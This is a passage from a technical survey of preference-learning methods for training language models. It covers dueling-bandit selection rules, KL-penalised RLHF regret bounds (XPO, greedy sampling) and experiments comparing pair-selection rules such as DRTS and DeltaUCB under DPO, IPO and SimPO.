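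Ailon and colleagues also tested Sparring, in which two bandit algorithms each choose one side of the comparison and both keep adapting. Sparring did clearly better than Doubler in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a regret bound for it. Keeping one side fixed, as Doubler does, seems to have made the proof possible but doesn't seem to have improved the algorithm.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, carry the idea over to reinforcement learning. They put an interface between the labeller and any standard algorithm that expects numerical rewards. The interface first runs a random policy to get one fixed answer, $a_0$, and keeps a set of reward functions that still fit the data. When the algorithm needs the reward of an answer $a$, the interface does the following:

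1. It checks whether the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how far $a$ is ahead of $a_0$. If they do, it returns that lead as the reward and doesn't query the labeller.
2. Otherwise it queries the labeller $m$ times about $a$ and $a_0$, and works backwards from the share of wins to the lead. A win rate of 88% means a lead of 2.
3. It returns that lead and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

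The standard algorithm needs as many answers as it would with real rewards. The number of queries grows with $d^2/\kappa^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the reward functions and κ is, as before, the slope of the response curve at its flattest point. This number doesn't grow with the number of answers the algorithm tries. The proof treats the $m$ responses about one pair as independent, which would probably require many different labellers in practice.

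Wang and colleagues also prove something that looks odd at first. If the labeller always picks the better answer, with no noise at all, the best policy can be impossible to identify. A noiseless labeller reveals the order of the rewards and nothing about their sizes, and choosing between policies with uncertain outcomes takes more than an order. (For picking one answer from a fixed pool, the order would be enough.)

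### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

For language models, the reference policy usually has a second job. Developers don't want training to push the model too far from where it started, since a model that only maximises an estimated reward tends to exploit the errors in the estimate. So they subtract a penalty. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is to give each answer than the reference is:

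$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big]$$

A policy that copies the reference pays nothing. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives once in 100 tries pays β × ln 100, or 4.6β. The policy that maximises $J$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,a)}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,b)}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

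It reweights the reference towards answers with high rewards and stays random. Some of the original papers use η for the weight of the penalty, and others use it for the inverse of that weight. Here β is always the weight and η its inverse, so a large η means a weak penalty.

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analysed preference learning with this penalty and proposed the GSHF (Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback) algorithm. The first answer in each query comes from a "main agent", the policy that maximises $J$ under the current reward estimate. The second comes from an "enhancer", which is used only to make the data useful.

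Later papers describe the enhancer inconsistently. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that it maximises uncertainty relative to the main agent. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists GSHF among the methods that don't deliberately explore. Each description fits one of the algorithm's two options.

Option I draws the second answer from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues recommend it when the learner starts with a large and varied set of older comparisons. Its guarantee depends on how well the old and new comparisons together cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. Option II draws the second answer from the policy whose difference from the main agent is most uncertain to the learner, as long as the information gained justifies moving that far from the main agent. Option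 II needs no older data, and about $d^2/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons are enough to get within ε of the best policy.

Only Option I is a best-versus-reference rule. Option II is closer to the dueling-bandit rules that pair a favourite with an uncertain challenger. It's hard to run on a language model because there is no formula for the uncertainty of a neural network. Xiong and colleagues list the substitutes that developers use, such as pairing models from different stages of training (as Anthropic did for Claude) or sampling the second answer at a different temperature (as Meta did for Llama 2).

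### A bonus for leaving the reference

A common way to collect preferences is to draw both answers from the current policy, label them, retrain and repeat. Xie and colleagues show that this can fail. They construct a case with only two possible answers in which the reference almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy trained this way for about the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best one. That is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01. The learner can't find out that the rare answer is better until the policy produces it.

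Their algorithm, XPO, makes two changes. It draws the second answer from the reference policy, and it adds a term to the training objective. The objective builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for $\pi^*$ read backwards. Up to a constant, the reward of an answer is $\beta\log(\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$, so any policy π implies a set of rewards $\hat r_\pi$. If $w_i$ and $l_i$ are the winner and loser in round $i$, and $b_i$ is the answer from the reference, XPO picks the policy that minimises

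$$c \sum_{i} \log \pi(b_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log s\big(\hat r_\pi(w_i) - \hat r_\pi(l_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the logistic function and $c$ sets the strength of the new term. The second sum is ordinary DPO and favours policies whose implied rewards fit the labels. The first sum lowers the probability of answers that the reference has already given. In the two-answer case, it moves probability from the common answer to the rare one, because no label yet counts against the rare one. The policy then produces the rare answer, and the labeller compares it with the common one.

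With this term, XPO needs about $e^{4R}\,C/\epsilon^2$ rounds, leaving out logarithms and some smaller factors, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. $C$ measures how well the best single distribution could cover every policy under consideration. In the two-answer case, a distribution that gives each answer half the time covers everything, so $C$ is at most 2. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β, but keeps the one on $R$.

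Xie and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for any fixed source of second answers, and for some that change, such as a random pick from all earlier policies. The reference policy is therefore a convenient choice, but the proof doesn't require it. In their small proof-of-concept experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO that lack the extra term while using much less preference data. The new term makes the objective non-convex, and they expect it to get harder to optimise as β shrinks, which is the case XPO is designed for.

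### Why greedy sampling works under the penalty

Wu and colleagues drop the exploration term altogether. Their algorithm is about as simple as an online method can be:

1. Start with the reference policy as the current policy.
2. Draw a prompt. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Record which answer the labeller prefers.
4. Find the reward function that makes all the labels so far most likely.
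5. Put this reward function into the formula for $\pi^*$. The result is the new current policy. Return to step 2.

Step 5 uses the estimate as it stands, with no bonus for uncertain answers, which is why they call it greedy. In most bandit problems a greedy algorithm can get stuck on a wrong favourite. A short lemma about the formula for $\pi^*$ rules this out here. Suppose that all rewards are between 0 and 1. Then $e^{\eta r}$ in the numerator is between 1 and $e^\eta$. The denominator is an average of such terms, so it is between 1 and $e^\eta$ as well. For any reward function and any answer, then,

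$$e^{-\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{\eta}$$

Every policy that could turn out to be optimal gives each answer with a probability within a factor of $e^\eta$ of the reference's. Because of the lower limit, the current policy never stops giving an answer altogether. If the reference gives three answers with equal probability and η is 1, each keeps at least a 12% chance, however badly it has done so far. The upper limit keeps the optimal policy from depending on answers the reference hardly ever gives. With the same η, if the reference gives an excellent answer once in a million tries, the optimal policy gives it at most 2.7 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses very little. The penalty therefore makes exploration unnecessary partly by preventing the optimal policy from giving such answers often.

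The proof goes from the lemma to a regret bound in three steps:

1. The loss from acting on an estimated reward is at most η times the average *squared* error of the estimate, averaged over the answers of some policy in the class.
2. By the lemma, that average can exceed the average over the pairs the labeller actually sees only by a factor that depends on η.
3. The squared errors on those pairs, added up over $T$ rounds, come to at most about $d\log T$, where $d$ again measures the complexity of the reward functions.

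The resulting bound is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\big(e^{\eta}\, d\, \log(MT/\delta)\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the bound fails. A version without rewards, in which the labeller's preferences can be of any kind, has the same form.

The regret is logarithmic because of the square in step 1. Estimation errors shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt t$. Without a penalty, the policy jumps to whichever answer has the highest estimate, and the loss can be as large as the error. Adding up $1/\sqrt t$ over 100,000 rounds gives about 630. With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly with the estimate, so a small error moves it only slightly away from its optimum. The objective is flat there, so the loss scales with the square of the error, roughly $1/t$, which adds up to about 12 over the same rounds.

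### How large the constant gets

The factor $e^\eta$ is harmless under a strong penalty and enormous under a weak one. Take three answers with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and a reference that picks among them at random:

| η | β | Chance that the optimal policy gives the best answer | Average reward it gives up | $e^\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51% | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 0.13 | 20 |
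| 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.003 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 0.02 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 5 × 10²¹ |

When η is 1, a learner with zero regret still gives the best answer only half the time, because regret here measures the distance from the penalised optimum.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best β for OpenAI's InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02. The table doesn't carry over directly because those rewards weren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, but the factor can also be estimated from the KL divergence. This divergence is an average of log-ratios, and the lemma caps each of them at η times the range of the rewards. Xiong and colleagues point out that the divergence can exceed 25 in ordinary RLHF training. A policy that far from its reference fits the lemma only if the factor is at least $e^{25}$, or about 72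 billion.

This makes it less clear that the logarithmic bound improves on XPO's square-root bound. If η is 10 and the other terms in both bounds are ignored, 22,000 log T is smaller than √T only after about 340 billion rounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exploration bonuses avoid the extra factor, and list as an open question whether it is unavoidable with greedy sampling.

The simulations don't show whether leaving out the bonus hurts. They used six fixed answers and η = 1, where the factor is only 2.7. Greedy sampling and the methods with bonuses had regret curves of similar shape, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. Leaving out the bonus is most likely to hurt at large η, which the simulations didn't test.

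### Searching for the best answer without a penalty

As η grows, the limits in the lemma widen until they exclude nothing. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the best answer, which the reference might never give. A greedy learner can then get stuck. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference always gives C, and the learner compares A and B with C once each. There is a 9% chance that A loses and B wins. The learner then rates B above A and shows B with C in every later round. B's estimate becomes accurate, but A's never changes because A is never shown again, so the learner keeps losing a reward of 1 per round.

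Drawing the reference answer at random from the pool avoids this trap, because A keeps turning up as the second answer. In a pool of 30, however, each answer is drawn on average only once in 30 rounds. If the answers have nothing in common, the learner needs about 12,000 rounds to compare each one 400 times.

Using a very weak penalty to approximate no penalty doesn't help either. If the reference picks at random among N answers, the penalised optimum loses at most β ln N of reward. For this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 with 30 answers, β must be about 0.003, which makes η about 340 and $e^\eta$ a 148-digit number.

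### What a comparison with a weak answer reveals

Even when a learner explores well enough, a weak reference keeps its comparisons on the flat part of the logistic curve. If an answer wins with probability $p$, the slope at that point is $p(1-p)$. A learner needs about $1/(p(1-p)\times 0.1^2)$ comparisons to measure a lead to within 0.1, counting one standard error:

| Lead of the favourite over the reference | Favourite wins | Slope | Comparisons to measure the lead to within 0.1 | Cost of ranking two favourites through the reference, relative to comparing them directly |
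|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 4 times |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 | 9.5 times |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 5,700 | 57 times |

The last column matters most for finding the best answer. Suppose that two answers are nearly equal. A learner that can't compare them directly has to measure each one's lead over the reference and subtract. Each answer gets only half the labels, and the errors of the two measurements add up. The learner therefore needs four times as many labels as a direct comparison would, even if the reference is as good as the two answers, and 57 times as many if the reference trails them by 4.

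Comparing the learner's favourite answer with a reference becomes less informative as the learner improves. At first the two are close in quality, and each label tells the learner a lot. Once the favourite beats the reference 98% of the time, an answer one reward point better than the favourite would beat the reference 99.3% of the time, and that difference is hard to notice. Compared directly with the favourite, the better answer would win 73% of the time.

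Li and Yan derive a lower bound from this. In their example, a bad answer has a reward of 0, the best answer has the highest possible reward, and a third answer has a reward 2 below that. The reference almost always gives the bad answer, so the labeller compares whichever good answer the policy picks with the bad one, and prefers the good one every time. The learner therefore rates the two good answers as equal, although a direct comparison would favour the better one 88% of the time. If the highest reward is 10 and the reference gives a good answer only about once in 5,500 draws, the learner can fail to tell the two apart for about 11,000 rounds.

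They present this as a problem for XPO, which draws its second answers the same way. It doesn't contradict XPO's guarantee, because with a reward range of 10 that guarantee allows for around $e^{40}$ rounds. The lower bound is also weaker than it sounds, since it holds with probability at least 1/64 and proves a loss of 0.01 per round. It shows that the exponential dependence on the reward range isn't just an artefact of the proof, but it doesn't show how often this affects real training.

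Drawing both answers from the current policy can also be uninformative. Li and Yan study VPO, an algorithm that does this and adds a bonus for answers whose lead over a fixed opponent is uncertain. In their example, the opponent is the best of three answers. The bonus favours the two bad answers because their distance from the best one is uncertain. VPO then compares the bad answers with each other, so the labels measure the difference in reward between those two, not their distance from the best. With probability at least 0.16, the best answer doesn't appear for a number of rounds exponential in $R/\beta$, and the policy loses at least 1/2 in each of them.

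Their own algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy, and measures uncertainty relative to the previous policy. It is much like Doubler, but updates the opponent every round instead of at the end of each epoch. Because the opponent improves along with the learner, the comparisons stay on the steep part of the curve for longer. Regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to √T when β is small, with no exponential factors. But the theorem covers only a single prompt with a finite pool, and the bound's other terms include the square of the pool size.

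### A larger pool or a larger set

A best-versus-reference rule draws its second answer once from a fixed policy, so the size of the pool doesn't affect that answer's distribution. A dueling-bandit rule can instead search a larger pool for a more informative pair.

A larger pool gives the user a better first answer but widens the gap in reward between it and the second. Suppose the rewards of the reference's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner can already pick out the best of N such answers. The best answer's average lead over a fresh draw from the reference is 0.56 for N = 2, 2.0 for N = 30 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. The slope of the logistic curve at those leads is 0.23, 0.10 and 0.04, so the learner gains less information from each label as the pool grows.

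XPO's bonus changes the first answer instead of the second, so it can steer the policy towards unexplored parts of a large pool. But a larger pool can only weaken XPO's guarantee, since $C$ can be as large as $N$ when the answers are unrelated.

The rule always shows two answers, its current best and one drawn from the reference, even when it is allowed to show more. None of its regret bounds depends on K, the maximum number of answers allowed, and its measured error stays flat as K grows.

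### The user who gets the weak answer

Almost all these guarantees leave out the regret from the reference answer. Wu and colleagues bound the regret of the current policy, which supplies only the first answer. Xiong and colleagues say explicitly that the asymmetry means they need not worry about how bad the enhancer's answers are.

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, separate two measures. *Cardinal regret* measures how far one policy per round falls short of the best, and a learner can keep it low by comparing that policy with a fixed base policy. *Dueling regret* averages the shortfalls of both policies compared. They argue that a company which shows users two replies usually wants both to be good. If the best answer scores 2 points higher than the reference, a best-versus-reference rule has a dueling regret of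 at least 1 per round however much it has learned, or at least 100,000 over 100,000 rounds, though its cardinal regret could be tiny.

| Work | Source of the second answer | What the guarantee charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Ailon and colleagues | the other side's choices in the previous epoch | both answers |
| Wang and colleagues | one fixed answer from a random policy | the final policy |
| Xiong and colleagues, Option I | reference policy | the best main agent found |
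| Xiong and colleagues, Option II | policy with the most uncertain difference from the first | the best main agent found |
| Xie and colleagues | reference policy, or any fixed policy | the final policy |
| Wu and colleagues | reference policy | the current policy |
| Li and Yan | the previous round's policy | the current policy |

The omission matters little in paid labelling, but in a consumer chatbot, half the replies in these comparisons would come from the old model throughout data collection.

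Kausik and colleagues also look for a general way to turn an algorithm with low cardinal regret into one with low dueling regret. Treating each pair of policies as a single option always fails, for the reason Saha gives. The version that works applies the principle of Saha's most-uncertain-pair rule to whole policies, without a fixed reference.

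## Choosing pairs from a large pool to train a model

Dueling-bandit rules are designed to find the best answer in the pool, while developers who pay for labels usually want a set of pairs that improves a model trained on them. Because the two goals seem similar, many researchers have taken selection rules from the bandit literature. Melikidze and colleagues tested three of those rules with their pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback. With the usual training method, all three produced worse training data than picking two answers at random.

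### How the experiment worked

The 30 models that wrote the answers came from 12 families and had between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. The main run used the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. The reward estimate was the average output of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model, and the disagreement among them was the margin of uncertainty.

The labeller was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won. The same pair should always get the same label, though the label for a close pair may well be wrong. In the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the worse of two nearly equal answers wins almost half the time.

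Melikidze and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs with DPO and measured the change in its average score on four benchmarks. Three test maths, instruction following and truthfulness respectively, and the fourth is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. The researchers also trained a reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

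### Two rules that look for a gap in quality

The pipeline also includes two new rules based on the *delta learning hypothesis*. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it could write itself.

In their simplest test, a small Llama model wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three such sections over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. Training it to imitate the three-section answers instead reduced the number to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of sections left it at 6.1. So DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, far past the preferred one.

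The same idea worked on a realistic task. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always treated the larger model's answer as the winner. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on an existing dataset, for which GPT-4o had picked the winners from much stronger models' answers, raised the average to 63.0.

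Melikidze and colleagues turned the hypothesis into selection rules that work with any pool. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) works like this:

1. Draw a random reward for each answer from its plausible range. Take the answer with the highest draw.
2. Draw again for every answer, and take the one with the lowest draw.
3. If both steps give the same answer, repeat step 2.

In the four-answer example, step 2 always picks D, because its whole range is below the others'. Step 1 picks A, B or C as ordinary Double Thompson Sampling does, so the labeller always sees D with one of the three better answers.

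DeltaUCB has no random draws:

1. For every ordered pair, take the top of the first answer's range and the bottom of the second's.
2. Convert the difference into the highest plausible chance that the first answer wins.
3. Show the pair for which this chance is highest.

The difference is 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3 for both A against D and B against D, which gives 0.909. For C against D it is 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4, which gives 0.917, so the rule picks C and D. It picks C over A because C might be excellent, which is how the rule explores.

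Both rules would work very badly in a live chatbot. If the estimates in the example are right, showing C and D gives a regret of 1.25 per round, compared with 0.05 for A and B, the pair that Double Thompson Sampling shows most often.

### What the rules produced

The table shows the labeller's average scores for the winning and losing answers, then the gains over the base model after DPO, then the gains of the separate reward model.

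| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
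| Large and small Qwen model, no labeller | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found strong answers, as they were designed to. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the two rules' poor results to this success. Once a rule has found the strong answers, it keeps comparing two of them, and those pairs lack the difference in quality that DPO learns from.

That explanation doesn't cover InfoMax, whose winning answers score lower than the average answer in a random pair. InfoMax selects for uncertainty in the reward estimates, which is highest for small, older models. These models sometimes write a good answer but often fail, so InfoMax mostly shows the labeller weak answers.

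In the table, rules with an average gap below 1 point gain at most 0.046 after DPO, and rules with a gap above 1.6 gain at least 0.111. Beyond that, a larger gap doesn't seem to help. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a scale of 1 to 5, then levelled off. That threshold isn't directly comparable with most of the gaps in the table. Geng and colleagues subtract the smaller model's average score from the larger model's, even though the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. In the table, only the gap for the pair of Qwen models is calculated this way. For every other rule, Melikidze and colleagues subtract the lower score from the higher one in each pair of answers, so even two equally good models would show a gap.

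The DPO result looks solid. Melikidze and colleagues repeated it on three other sets of prompts, with up to 272,000 prompts each. Across all four sets, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained between 0.088 and 0.127, random pairs between 0.033 and 0.052, and the three dueling-bandit rules at most 0.023. About half of DRTS's gain in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS still gains 0.083, random pairs 0.036 and Double Thompson Sampling 0.019. They also repeated the selection with five random seeds. DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, slightly less than in the table but more than twice the gain from random pairs.

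The two rules also need far fewer labels. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from these rules did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs from the random or dueling-bandit rules. The rules reduce only the labelling, since all 30 models still have to answer every prompt, which took about 600 GPU hours.

### Training a reward model is a different test

InfoMax did better than random pairs for the reward model by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a significant difference. It was also ahead on two of the other three sets of prompts, by 0.021 and 0.031, but on the largest set it was 0.054 behind. InfoMax therefore seems about as good as random selection for training a reward model, and much worse for DPO.

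The table also suggests that DRTS and DeltaUCB produce the best reward models, but this is less certain than the DPO result. Over the five seeds, they averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the single random run at +0.278. DeltaUCB's +0.339 in the table is five standard deviations above its five-seed average, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues tuned each rule separately for DPO and for reward modelling, and the repeated runs may have used the DPO settings.

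The two tests differ most clearly on the pair of Qwen models, which gave the largest gain after DPO and by far the smallest for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the data. A reward model trained only on these two models' answers has probably learned to tell the models apart, which helps little in judging answers from other sources.

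### Why close contests can be poor training data

The DPO results seem to contradict basic statistics. A close contest should be the most informative kind, since the logistic curve is steepest there.

Zhao and Jun (2026) build a selection rule on this in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair. For each pair, their rule takes the margin of uncertainty on the difference in reward and subtracts the size of the estimated difference. The result is how much further the margin has to shrink before it is clear which answer is better. In the four-answer example, with the margins added together, the result is 0.7 for B and C, 0.4 for A and B, and −0.6 for C and D. The rule would pick B and C, as InfoMax does. It would not pick C and D, DeltaUCB's choice, because it is already clear that C is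 better.

Their theorem suggests how many labels this can save. Suppose there are 100 pairs with nothing in common, and the better answer leads by 1 in all of them except one, where it leads by 0.1. A rule based only on the width of the margins needs about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one requires. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their rule gave a more accurate reward model than random selection and four other methods. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

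Part of the conflict disappears because "close contests are the most informative" assumes that everything else is equal. With linear rewards, the information that a comparison gives about a feature's weight is

$$p(1-p)\,g^2$$

where $p$ is the chance that the better answer wins and $g$ is how far the two answers differ on that feature. Suppose that the feature has a weight of 1 and the answers differ on nothing else, so that the gap in reward equals $g$. The information is then 0.06 for a gap of 0.5, 0.20 for a gap of 1, and 0.28 for a gap of 4. It peaks at 0.44, for a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. A close contest is therefore uninformative if the contest is close because the answers are nearly the same. It is highly informative if the answers are very different and their strengths happen to balance. Two strong answers from large models are probably often of the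 first kind.

The rest of the conflict comes from the difference between estimating a reward and shifting a policy. A label is informative if the reward model couldn't have predicted it, but a pair is good training data if the policy's probabilities don't yet reflect the difference between the two answers. In the example, the reward model already reliably predicts that D is bad, so a label for A and D adds almost no information. But the policy may still produce answers like D, and training on the pair makes that less likely.

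If this is right, the labels on these pairs shouldn't matter much, and some evidence supports this. The Qwen pairs in the table gave the largest gain after DPO without any labels. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs they had first labelled by model size. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the original labels, and the model trained on the new labels scored 62.9, against 63.4 with the old ones. Developers may therefore not need to pay for labels on very uneven pairs. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test DRTS with the reward model's own predictions as labels, which would show how much the labeller adds.

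DPO also has a problem with pairs of good answers, because it lowers the probability of the loser. Geng and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, paired with answers from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, made it worse than before training. The probability of both answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that this is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

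Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the two answers' scores and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. The model did best with the widest gaps and worst with the narrowest. However, the narrow-gap pairs became useful when the model learned to imitate the winning answer and ignored the losing one, so at least some of the trouble with these pairs comes from the DPO objective. Pang and colleagues recommend training with DPO on the wide-gap pairs first, then by imitation on the narrow-gap ones.

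Some developers already choose pairs with wide gaps in score. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored four answers to each prompt, and the developers trained on the best and the worst with DPO. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't just learn to write longer or shorter answers.

### The training method changes the ranking

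Melikidze and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs with two alternatives to DPO. IPO maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO compares the probabilities of the two answers after adjusting for their length. The table gives the average gain across all four benchmarks, with the average excluding AlpacaEval 2 in brackets.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
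| Random pair | +0.046 (+0.036) | +0.123 (+0.027) | +0.166 (+0.057) |
| InfoMax | +0.016 (+0.016) | −0.264 (−0.324) | +0.013 (+0.005) |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 (+0.019) | +0.128 (+0.012) | +0.103 (−0.041) |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 (+0.013) | +0.007 (+0.005) | +0.007 (+0.003) |
| DRTS | +0.127 (+0.083) | +0.158 (+0.064) | +0.181 (+0.070) |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 (+0.067) | +0.126 (+0.057) | +0.175 (+0.064) |

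Random pairs and Double Thompson Sampling do much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only with large datasets. With SimPO and all 60,000 pairs, DRTS scores 0.015 higher than random pairs, which is about the variation between random seeds. The main advantage of DRTS over random selection is therefore that it needs fewer labels.

The improvement comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. With SimPO, the model trained on Double Thompson Sampling's pairs gained 0.536 on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 0.058 on maths and 0.147 on instruction following. When AlpacaEval 2 is left out, DRTS and DeltaUCB are the only rules in the table that gain at least 0.05 with every method.

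The size of the gap alone doesn't explain two of the results. The average gap for MaxMinLCB is only slightly smaller than for Double Thompson Sampling (0.18 against 0.27), yet MaxMinLCB gains almost nothing with any of the methods. Double Thompson Sampling picks its answers at random, so they may be more varied, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference. Training with IPO on InfoMax's pairs cut the model's accuracy on maths problems from 76% to about zero.

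### When all the answers come from one model

When the candidate answers come from thirty models of very different quality, a selection rule can find many pairs that differ in quality. Many developers instead draw all the candidates from the model they are training, and the evidence for active selection in that setting is mixed.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SEA, an early success. SEA takes candidate answers from the current policy and picks the first by Thompson sampling. If the readers are users, it picks the second by Thompson sampling too, so that both answers are good. If they are paid labellers, it picks the answer whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain result. In the four-answer example, that would be C if the first answer is A.

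Liu and colleagues compared these two versions with a third rule that picks the most uncertain pair. The version for users showed the best answers during training, but the version for paid labellers produced the best final model, followed by the most-uncertain-pair rule. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker final model from the version for users to its pairing of answers of similarly high quality, which reduces exploration and leads to smaller updates to the policy. Melikidze and colleagues later gave much the same explanation.

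On a summarisation task with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA reached the same win rates as ordinary online DPO with between a half and a fifth of the queries. It gained both from better selection and from training the policy on labels that its own reward models predicted. An older method used for comparison, Active Preference Learning (APL), saved many queries with a 1-billion-parameter model but almost none with the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

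*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL again with newer models of up to 7 billion parameters. The labellers ranged from a weak reward model to versions of GPT-5, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. APL had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

It isn't clear whether this result counts against choosing closely matched pairs or pairs with a wide gap, because two papers describe APL's selection rule in opposite ways. Oh and colleagues say it picks the pairs with the *largest* difference in the rewards that the policy implies. *CoAct* (2026), which uses the preference-certainty half of APL as a baseline, says it picks the cases in which the model is *least* certain which answer is better.

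APL did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to be harmless. Some of the runs with random pairs badly damaged the model. Its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one labeller and 12.4 with another, and varied widely between runs. With APL, accuracy changed by +0.1 and −0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for sturdier models. APL therefore seems to protect a fragile model against rare but severe failures, which might justify the extra time in some cases.

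Oh and colleagues think that random selection does well because modern models already know most of what they need, so any reasonable sample of their answers is a good one. Another possibility is that one model's answers are too alike for a selection rule to make much difference. Melikidze and colleagues have a result that points this way. They ran DRTS on smaller pools and trained with DPO on each:

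| Pool | Answers per prompt | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 30 | +0.112 |
| The 15 largest | 15 | +0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | 15 | +0.073 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | 10 | +0.090 |

With only the largest models, DRTS did no better than the dueling-bandit rules did with the full pool, even though it tries to pick pairs with the widest gap. Ten models that differed greatly in quality did better than fifteen similar ones, and adding the other twenty models raised the gain by only 0.022. For this kind of training, a larger pool helps mainly if it contains worse answers as well as better ones.

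## What a larger set reveals: naming a winner versus giving a ranking

All the rules so far show the labeller two answers. In *PAC Battling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan let the learner show K answers at a time and work out how many queries it needs to find a near-best one. Larger sets barely reduce that number if the labeller only names the best answer, but having the labeller rank the top m answers reduces it by a factor of roughly m.

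### Finding a near-best answer

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The learner chooses when to stop, but with probability at least 1 − δ it must return a near-best answer, one that would beat the best answer more than 1/2 − ε of the time. If ε is 0.05, any answer whose reward is within 0.2 of the best qualifies. The N answers have unrelated rewards, so the learner has to find out about each one separately.

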